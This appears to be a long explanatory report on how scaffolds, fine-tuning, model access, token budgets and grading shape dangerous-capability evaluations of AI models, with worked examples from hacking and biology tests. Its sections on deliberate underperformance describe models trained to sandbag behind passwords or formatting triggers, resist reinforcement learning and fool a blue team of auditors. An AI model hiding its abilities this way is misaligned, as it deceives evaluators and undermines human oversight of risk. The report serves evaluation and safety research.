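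*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could exploit flaws in the kernel, the core of an operating system. When given a reference proof of concept to start from, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 of 25 Linux tasks in one scaffold, Claude Code, and 10 in another, OpenCode. On Windows, it solved 5 of 20 tasks in Claude Code and 6 in OpenCode. To see how much scores vary by chance, Jang and colleagues repeated the Linux test five times with another model, GPT-5.4, which solved between 8 and 13 tasks. Given that variation, the Linux gap between scaffolds is probably real, but the Windows gap could be noise.

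Some coding results suggest that stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, and a narrower range of 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. However, the second range mixes two models, and high scores leave less room for scaffolds to make a difference.

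Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, then tested five models in three scaffolds on general office-assistant tasks. The prediction failed. On the harder tasks, the strongest Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 14 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, or 28 points higher after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. One scaffold had different tools from the other two, which may account for part of the gap. Neither of these sources tested a dangerous capability, but they give developers little reason to assume that a better model needs less elicitation.

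### When a scaffold reveals ability and when it supplies it

A developer might object that almost any model could pass with enough help, and that the success would then be due to the scaffold. This is right when the scaffold contains knowledge or finished work that the model could not have produced. But if the scaffold removes an obstacle and the model still does the difficult part of the task, the success is evidence of the model's own ability.

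One way to tell these apart is to keep the scaffold the same and change the model. With the same Naptime tools and ten attempts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.12. The tools did not contain the answers, so most of the difference must come from the models. Kang and colleagues' scaffold also seems to reveal ability, since it mainly keeps a model from giving up.

If a much weaker model does just as well in the same scaffold, the scaffold probably accounts for most of the performance. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites a finding by AISLE that small open-weight models in well-engineered scaffolds can match the leading models on some hacking tasks.

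Jang and colleagues' reference proof of concept more clearly supplied ability, because someone else had already done part of the task. It raised the best Linux score from 14 to 23 out of 25 and the best Windows score from 1 to 8 out of 20. The model still mattered, since Claude Haiku 4.5 solved nothing in Claude Code with or without the proof of concept.

An attacker can also give a model some feedback. Shi and colleagues let models check how close an input came to its target, which raised the average score of seven models from 19.3% to 36.4%. An attacker with the source code could build a tool that shows which parts of a program an input reaches. But some of the benchmark's feedback came from comparing the model's attempt with an input already known to work, which an attacker looking for something new would not have.

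For a claim about danger, whether an attacker could put the same combination together matters more than which part of it produced the result. Proofs of concept for known flaws are sometimes public, so an attacker who targets people slow to install updates might have one. For that attacker, the relevant score is 23 out of 25. For an attacker hunting for unknown flaws, even 14 is too high, because the models in that test still received a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it.

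Lee and Brumley set too low a "practical ceiling" for a public model. They use the developer's own tool as the ceiling, on the grounds that attackers would use it too. But attackers can use other developers' tools, and Qwen3.7-Max did more than twice as well in Anthropic's tool as in its own developer's. Attackers can also write their own scaffolds. Kang and colleagues' improved scaffold needs no further training of the model, and a run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost an average of $2.82 in tokens. An attacker would still have to set up the target software and replace the benchmark's automatic checks on progress, which is harder than paying for the tokens.

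At the other extreme, a team of experts might spend months building their knowledge of exploits into a scaffold. If the model then succeeded, that would be little evidence of how much it helps those experts, who could perhaps have written the exploits themselves. But if they published the scaffold, a beginner could use it to get results that neither the beginner nor the model could have achieved alone. A claim that a model is too weak to help beginners could then become false without any change to the model. Testers who make such a claim should say which scaffolds they tried and what skills and resources they assumed an attacker would have.

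## Can fine-tuning or deeper access reveal abilities that prompting misses?

Anyone who can use a model can change the prompt or write a new scaffold. But unless the weights are public, an outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to fine-tune a model, study its internal activity or test a version that doesn't refuse. The access a developer grants is therefore part of the specification, and it limits what the evaluator can find.

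### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internals and fine-tune it on their own data. White-box access lets them see and change all of the model's internal activity. Evaluators also need information about the model and time to test it, so the paper defines access levels that combine model access, information and time.

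| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including a version that doesn't refuse, the model's written reasoning, and the option to turn off safety filters | Minimal, such as the system prompt and brief statements about the company's own test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on any data, and the probability of each possible next token | Substantial, such as a detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
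| AL3 | Also full access to internal activity, and fine-tuning towards any objective | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The 20 days come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in detail. Evaluators have often had less than AL1. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had a week at most with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Developers worry that deeper access could leak trade secrets or ways around their safeguards, and that supervising it would take staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these problems and could already offer AL2.

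They consider fine-tuning access especially valuable when users can fine-tune the model themselves. An evaluator who can only prompt such a model has fewer options than an attacker, so a null result is weak evidence about what the attacker could do.

### Models with a hidden ability

A failed test can have many causes, so it is hard to tell which elicitation methods work. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained a model to do a task well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the programming version, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters imitated a model with 1 billion. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared their results with the model's score with the password.

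On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one subject often unlocked the ability in other subjects too, even when each subject had its own password.

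The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model did better than that model but often stayed far below its hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

If testers have no demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its successes. This recovered most of the programming ability but did much worse in mathematics, where the model being imitated was so weak that there were few successes to reward.

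*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared more methods and added a lock that is harder to open. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues hid two abilities, writing programs and answering multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, in models that included versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Some models had an ordinary password lock. Others also went through "circuit-breaking", which trains a model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to change when the password is missing.

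Prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model on the multiple-choice questions, but on programming, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Both training on correct programs and training the models not to refuse worked. A team that had checked its prompting methods on multiple-choice questions and then used them on programming would have wrongly concluded that the circuit-broken models couldn't program. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning whenever possible.

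That advice depends on having enough good demonstrations. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) retested both kinds of lock on Mistral models, fine-tuning with only a few demonstrations. Its last method trains adjustments to selected attention heads, which are small components inside the model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and "instruct" marks models trained to follow instructions.

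| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the first words of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Put five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tune the whole model | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tune a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
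| Adjust selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, both prompting methods clearly beat both kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, which fits the earlier finding that multiple-choice questions need hundreds of demonstrations. The two prompting methods also differed greatly from each other. On the circuit-broken base model, showing solved examples gave 26.8% accuracy, about what guessing would give with four options, while starting the answer for the model gave 60.8%. No method was best on all four models, so a statement that a model still failed after fine-tuning means little unless it includes the number and source of the demonstrations.

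Access to a model's internals has also proved more useful than it first seemed. In *The Elicitation Game*, steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, failed on the multiple-choice questions. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) instead set the activity along that direction to the value it has when the model answers honestly. On the password-locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*, this method closed 99% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 94% for the base version and 44% for Gemma-2-9B. The method failed on circuit-broken models.

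But Le and colleagues used the password to identify honest activity in these models, and an evaluator who had the password wouldn't need to elicit anything. Niyigaba and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the start of the model's answer and using the resulting activity as a substitute for honest activity.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, and attackers can train away the model's refusals. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Their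 conclusion is therefore an unusually clear example of a claim that a capability is absent at a stated level of effort.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then used reinforcement learning to train it to answer specialist questions with a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

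On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while a version fine-tuned to remove refusals scored higher than human experts. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with a version of OpenAI's o3 that didn't refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

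In cybersecurity, fine-tuning raised the score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. The team also tried training on successful examples and having the model choose among several next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points. The team concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

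The biology conclusion is fairly well supported. The team didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. However, a model that adds little danger beyond existing models can still be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

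The evidence on cybersecurity is weaker. Most of the failures came from general problems such as wasting time, misusing tools and giving up too soon, and the scaffolds were basic. Kang and colleagues later greatly raised the scores of other open-weight models with a scaffold that kept them from giving up. An attacker might likewise have gained more from a better scaffold than from the fine-tuning OpenAI tried.

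### Two purposes of elicitation

OpenAI designed its experiment to show what human attackers could achieve. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this "human-bounding" elicitation. The testers stand in for the attackers, so the result is convincing if the testers have more skill and labour than the attackers. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for instance, probably has more of both than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model.

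That comparison can go out of date as people discover better ways to fine-tune models and build scaffolds. If the weights are secure on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests and respond to what it finds. After an open release, it can still repeat the tests but cannot withdraw the model, and no team of testers can find everything the whole research community might.

Redwood Research calls the other purpose "generalization-bounding" elicitation, which aims to show what a model might do if something in ordinary use, without any attacker, brings out an ability the tests missed. A password-locked model, whose behaviour changes completely when a particular string appears, is an artificial example. Hiring more skilled testers gives less reassurance here, because the trigger could be something no tester would think to try. Testers have to show that they have removed whatever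 was suppressing the ability.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model could hide an ability by sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Redwood Research compares the situation to a warden asking a prisoner to try to escape, to see how clever the prisoner is. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could have a similar reason to fail. Developers could also train a model to underperform, either to mislead evaluators or by accident, for instance through a superficial attempt to remove dangerous knowledge.

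Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic held a contest to see whether testers could catch models that hide their abilities (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless they received a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team had trained odd habits into two of them to arouse suspicion. A blue team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified only one of the five correctly. It was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment, although Cedar was underperforming on several tests.

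The other underperforming model, Oak, did badly only on capture-the-flag tasks. Its "password" was the layout of the text describing its tools. Oak imitated a weaker model when that text was indented by the usual four spaces and performed at its full ability when it was indented by two. Running the tasks ten thousand times in the normal format would only have measured the imitation more precisely. The same would be true of a model that recognised a test from some feature present in every run. More runs of the same kind reduce the effect of chance, but they don't reveal a hidden ability when all the failures have the same cause.

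Fine-tuning on just one correct demonstration of the task removed the underperformance in both models. Training on other tasks helped with Cedar but did not work against selective underperformance like Oak's. Training the models not to refuse recovered none of the lost performance in either, although it had worked on programming in *The Elicitation Game*. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on the kind of task they are testing.

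According to Redwood Research, fine-tuning should work only if the model underperforms on the training tasks as well as the test tasks, because otherwise training has nothing to correct. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one task and that task is in the test set, training may not fix the problem. The demonstrations also have to be at least as good as the best work the model can do, which will be difficult if a model becomes better than any human at the task.

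Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it can only reward behavior the model produces. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to hold back could resist this training, although fine-tuning on demonstrations recovered their abilities.

### Teaching a skill instead of revealing it

Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score by teaching it something new. The password raised Oak's score on the capture-the-flag tasks by 13 percentage points, but training on one demonstration raised it by 35. The extra 22 points may reflect new skill or existing ability that the password didn't bring out. The testers also kept the training checkpoint that scored highest on the test itself, which probably inflated the gain a little.

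Harmless models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the blue team kept suspecting it of underperforming. After training on a single winning game of tic-tac-toe, most models scored close to 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, provided that the prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. They would accept a request to translate French words, but not a prompt that contains a French dictionary. By this definition, a model that succeeds only after being taught did not have the ability before. As with scaffolds, though, a claim about danger depends on what attackers could do themselves. Attackers can fine-tune gpt-oss, so it hardly matters whether OpenAI's fine-tuning revealed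 biological knowledge or added it. But if users cannot fine-tune a closed model, a score that includes newly taught skill overstates what they can get from it.

If a model still fails after training that could have taught it a skill, the claim that it lacks the skill is stronger than one based on prompting alone. Testers still need to show that the training could have worked, for example by using it to recover a similar ability from a locked model.

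Success on password-locked models is only partial evidence that a method would reveal a naturally hidden ability. Password locks may be unusually easy to remove because they rely on one simple rule. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that acquired it later. A model that deliberately underperforms might be easier to catch if it writes down its reasons, or harder if it adapts to the testers' methods.

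Redwood Research thinks that testing elicitation on several kinds of artificial underperformance would largely answer this worry. But such experiments can only cover abilities that researchers already know how to bring out, because they have to compare the result with the model's score when it isn't underperforming.

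## How much can the time and computing budget change the conclusion?

A model with the right prompt, tools and training can still fail a test because the testers stop it before it finishes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw this when it gave GPT-5.5 six hacking tasks that AISI expected would take a human expert at least eight hours each. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the model solved five on every attempt. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt once the testers removed the limit.

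### What an unfinished run shows

A token budget limits how many tokens a model may use in one attempt. Testers often count everything the model reads as well as everything it writes. An agent typically rereads its history of commands and results at every step, so the total can reach millions even if the agent writes far less. Some scaffolds, including the one by Kang and colleagues, summarise the history when it grows too long, a technique called compaction.

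Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, asked a small model several times to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019^8 + 1, which is 97, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt. In one attempt, the model found it after 1,478 tokens. In another, it made an arithmetic mistake and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it was trying the small primes one by one and had got as far as 43 when it reached the limit. With a few more tokens, it might have reached 97, or it might have made a mistake first.

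Statisticians call the third attempt a censored observation, the same term they use when a medical study ends while a patient is still alive. If T is the number of tokens the model would have needed and C is the limit, the testers learn only that T > C. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that run out of time. If the model could never solve the task, T is infinite, but testers can't tell this from a run they stopped.

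Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 10 end in a correct answer, 30 end in a wrong one and 60 hit the budget limit. Its success rate within this budget is 10%, and its accuracy among the 40 finished attempts is 25%. If every attempt had continued until the model answered, the success rate could have been anywhere from 10% to 70%. Counting the 60 unfinished attempts as failures is correct for a claim about this budget, but it can badly understate how often the model would succeed with a larger one.

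Testers therefore need to record why each run ended. If most runs hit the limit, a larger budget might change the result. If the model usually stopped by itself, as in the exploit runs that Kang and colleagues examined, extra tokens will go unused if nothing else changes.

### One long attempt or many short ones

Testers can use extra tokens to allow longer attempts or more of them. Suppose a hacking task takes at least 30 million tokens and the testers have 100 million. If they make ten attempts of 10 million tokens each, the model will fail every time. If they make two attempts of 50 million, it has two chances to succeed. The ten failures would not be evidence that the model is unable to do the task, because every attempt was too short.

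McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared these two ways of spending the same total. They tested six models on five benchmarks, with at least five attempts per task, and calculated how often a model would succeed at least once if they divided its tokens among ten shorter attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level questions, the average success rate rose from 42% with one long attempt to 61% with ten short ones. On FrontierMath, which consists of advanced mathematics problems on which the models could run code, it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts. Short attempts became the better choice at about 22,000 tokens each on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at about a million each on FrontierMath.

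Hacking a network is probably more like FrontierMath in this respect, because the model has to run commands and build on the results. If it needs a stolen password to reach the next machine, it has to steal that password again in each new attempt.

### Hacking tests with larger budgets

AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, each tested models on part of its private collection of hacking tasks, with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The models were released before or during November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. McFadyen's team reused AISI's data for a suite of 71 tasks, where 8% would be about six tasks.

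AISI's success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. Gaining another 5.4 points would mean raising the budget from 50 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

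Older models gained less from the extra tokens. Many lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly just cost more money. A tester who found in 2024 that a larger budget made no difference may well have been right, but that finding doesn't apply to newer models.

AISI also uses "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. In one of them, The Last Ones, the model must complete 32 steps in a corporate network to steal data from a protected database. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from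 the person running the model.

No model in that study finished The Last Ones, and the best run completed 22 steps. Later, GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could finish the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A team that capped the budget at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded no completed attacks for either model, and could have reported that neither could complete it.

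The choice of model still mattered more than the budget. At a fixed 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. These networks had no active defenders, so finishing the attack does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

### Time horizons

Evaluators often summarise a model's ability as a time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Kwa and West work at METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI models could pose catastrophic risks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed with a given reliability. Length means the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. To calculate the horizon, evaluators estimate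 how long each task takes a human, fit a curve for the model's chance of success against task length, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI chose this low limit so that it could compare models over time, and acknowledged that the resulting estimates understate what the models can do.

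When AISI later recalculated the horizons with larger budgets, it found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure is rough. In AISI's earlier account of the task suite, the longest task took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so the estimate probably comes from extending the curve beyond the tasks AISI had. AISI had also said that without the 2.5-million limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours is better evidence because it falls well within the range of the tasks.

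A budget limit lowers the horizon because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found that the tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a human would take. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Short tasks still fit within the limit, so the average score may look respectable even when the model had no chance of completing the tasks that matter most for a serious attack.

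The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. When AISI used 50 million tokens, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. If a 4.7-month doubling time were corrected by that much, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months and grow from 2 hours to 16 hours in about 9 months instead of 14. A developer who scheduled its next round of tests using the slower trend would then be about five months late.

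### Where a larger budget adds little

McFadyen and colleagues found that extra tokens help much more on some kinds of task than on others. Besides their five main benchmarks, they used AISI's data on hacking challenges and The Last Ones. They used one simple scaffold for all the main benchmarks, let models submit many answers, and stopped a run when a model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. In half the runs on the main benchmarks, they told the model how its answer had scored.

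The table shows how much scores rose on average when the token budget increased from the top of the usual range to the highest level tested. A model counts as still improving if its score was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at that highest level.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit tested | Average gain (points) | Models still improving at the limit |
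|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Some |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Some |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None of 6 |
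| AISI's hacking challenges | not given | 50 million | not given | All 10 |
| The Last Ones (network attack) | not given | 100 million | not given | 3 of 5 |

The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems, so 11.7 points amounts to little more than one problem. The small gains on the two software benchmarks partly reflect the token budget at which the comparison started. AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. The two findings are compatible if most of the improvement comes in the first few million tokens, but a reader who saw only the small gains would think budgets matter much less than a reader who saw only AISI's result.

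METR also found little benefit from a very large token budget on software tasks. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.5 in which the score still seemed to be rising as the model neared its limit of 8 million tokens. METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. This is good evidence that 8 million tokens were enough for that model on those tasks, but weaker evidence about much longer projects. When Epoch AI, a research group, asked models to rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not.

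On HealthBench, every model's performance levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. A model cannot test its medical advice on a patient. Performance on written questions about biological weapons may level off too, although McFadyen and colleagues did not test any.

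Even the HealthBench result depends on which of a model's answers is counted. When McFadyen and colleagues counted the best of a model's repeated answers instead of its first, the share of attempts that reached their pass mark rose by 14 percentage points. Models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Most of the benefit came within three answers, which used few tokens. An expert who could recognise the good answer would get more from the model than its last answer suggests, but a beginner might not.

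How runs ended also helps explain the differences. On FrontierMath, when models weren't told whether they were right, only 6% of runs used up the budget, and the rest ended because the model kept repeating itself. On TerminalBench, 34% used it up. More tokens alone would probably not have helped most of the FrontierMath runs, but they might have helped some of the TerminalBench runs succeed.

### The evaluators' own time

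The time testers have to work with a model is also part of the budget. In 2024, METR tested OpenAI's first reasoning models before their release. It received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and finished testing on 9 September. The models scored no higher than the best public model at the time, as OpenAI (2024) reported in its system card. But METR said it could not confidently set an upper bound on their abilities, because a small amount of work on the scaffold had already raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

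METR had a similar problem when it tested an early version of the full o1. With a scaffold adapted to the model, o1 did about as well as humans who had two hours per task. But METR estimated that around 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious, such as failures to use the tools correctly. OpenAI (2024) adds in the December system card for o1 that METR didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. More time would probably have helped METR fix some of these failures, and OpenAI could have sped up the work by sharing the formats.

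Six days is very little for this kind of work. METR currently says a time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. The testers first learn how the model behaves and adjust the scaffold on a small set of tasks. They then launch about 1,000 runs on a separate set, restart those that break, and check for cheating and whether the model had enough tokens. The runs should take only about a day, so a larger computing budget would not shorten the process much.

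OpenAI's results for o1-preview also changed over three months. In both system cards, the model had 12 attempts at each hacking challenge and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. In September, OpenAI reported that the model solved none of the college-level challenges. In December, it reported 25%, and attributed what it called slight differences from the earlier results to an updated evaluation method. The update may have changed the tasks as well as the elicitation. Still, a reader who relied on the September figure would have believed that the model lacked an ability that OpenAI measured in the same model in December.

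In December, OpenAI warned that its tests gave only a lower bound on capability and that longer attempts, among other changes, could reveal more. It also rated o1 as low risk in cybersecurity because the model did not sufficiently advance real-world exploitation. A lower bound can support that rating only if there is also reason to think the model's true ability is not much higher.

### How to choose a budget

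Irregular suggests using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If the limit on each attempt is very low, almost nothing succeeds and each success is expensive. If it is very high, the testers pay to continue runs after the model has made a fatal mistake. Here is an invented example with 20 attempts at each limit.

| Limit per attempt | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
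|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | $20 | 1 | $20 |
| 10 million tokens | $70 | 7 | $10 |
| 50 million tokens | $180 | 9 | $20 |

The 10-million limit uses the least compute per success, and AISI recommends looking for this minimum to avoid using more compute than necessary. But the 50-million limit brings two more successes, and if they come on tasks that the model never solves with less, a team that chose the 10-million limit would miss them. The method has a more basic problem when testers want to show that a model lacks a capability. If the model never succeeds, calculating the compute per success means dividing by zero, so they cannot find a minimum.

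Another approach is to raise the budget until the score stops rising. AISI wants evaluators to report the whole capability curve, which shows the score at every budget, and is working on a "minimum informative budget" beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the curve by looking at the last doubling:

$$g = \frac{y(C) - y(C/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

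Here y(C) is the score at the limit C, in percentage points, and g is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat growth as weak if g is below 1. On the 71 hacking challenges, with five attempts at each, one extra success in the last doubling of the limit gives a g of 0.94, and two give 1.9. One chance success can therefore decide whether growth counts as weak, so testers should make more attempts near the limit before concluding that growth is weak.

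A curve that stays at zero is especially easy to misread. On The Last Ones, the curve for completed attacks stayed at zero up to 30 million tokens, but models had already made measurable progress at 10 million, so counting completed steps gives an earlier warning. A curve can also stay flat because of the scaffold, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo until Project Naptime gave the model better tools.

Readers can make these checks only if testers publish their limits. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of scores on their main benchmarks. Of these, 69% gave no token limit and 77% gave no time limit.

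The right budget for testing a claim about misuse also depends on the attacker. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which almost any criminal could afford. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 at the average price, so cost is a poor reason for a large developer to stop at 2.5 million tokens. An attacker with the same money could make 355 attempts at a single target. Testers concerned about government hackers would need to run much longer attempts, and many more of them.

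Token prices also change. If the price halves, an attacker who could afford 50 million tokens can afford 100 million. A developer that relies on attackers having limited money should state the amount it assumed and repeat the test when prices fall.

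## How much can the grader change the conclusion?

After a model has finished its attempts, someone has to decide which ones succeeded. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a short program can compare the model's answer with the hidden text. For a laboratory protocol or a plan for a phishing campaign, testers usually write a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain. A human expert or, far more cheaply, another language model then grades the answer against the rubric. *Best Practice*, guidance from nine countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that automatic grading can push testers towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score.

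Testers also decide whether a partial solution earns partial credit. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo's 0.20 in the Project Naptime retest would have been zero. Testers then have to combine the results into one number. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of five hacking tasks. It fails every attempt at three tasks, solves the fourth once and solves the fifth five times. Ten of its 44 failures are refusals or answers that the grader can't read.

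| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Tasks solved in more than half of the attempts | 0% |
| Successful share of all attempts | 12% |
| Successful share, leaving out refusals and unreadable answers | 15% |
| Tasks solved at least once (pass@10) | 40% |
| Success rate on the model's best task | 50% |

If the pass mark is 20%, the model fails under the first three rules and passes easily under the last two. The network suggests using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. The last two rules are closer to the situation of an attacker who can choose a target and keep trying.

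### When the verdicts are wrong

All of those scores assume that the grader judged each attempt correctly. Let p be the model's true success rate, s the share of real successes that the grader accepts, and c the share of failures that it rejects. On average, the testers will then see

$$\text{observed rate} = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

The first term represents the successes the grader recognises, and the second represents the failures it mistakenly accepts. If s = 0.5 and c = 1, a true rate of 20% produces an observed rate of 10%. With a threshold of 15%, the grader's mistakes would be enough to make the model appear to fall below the threshold when its true rate is above it.

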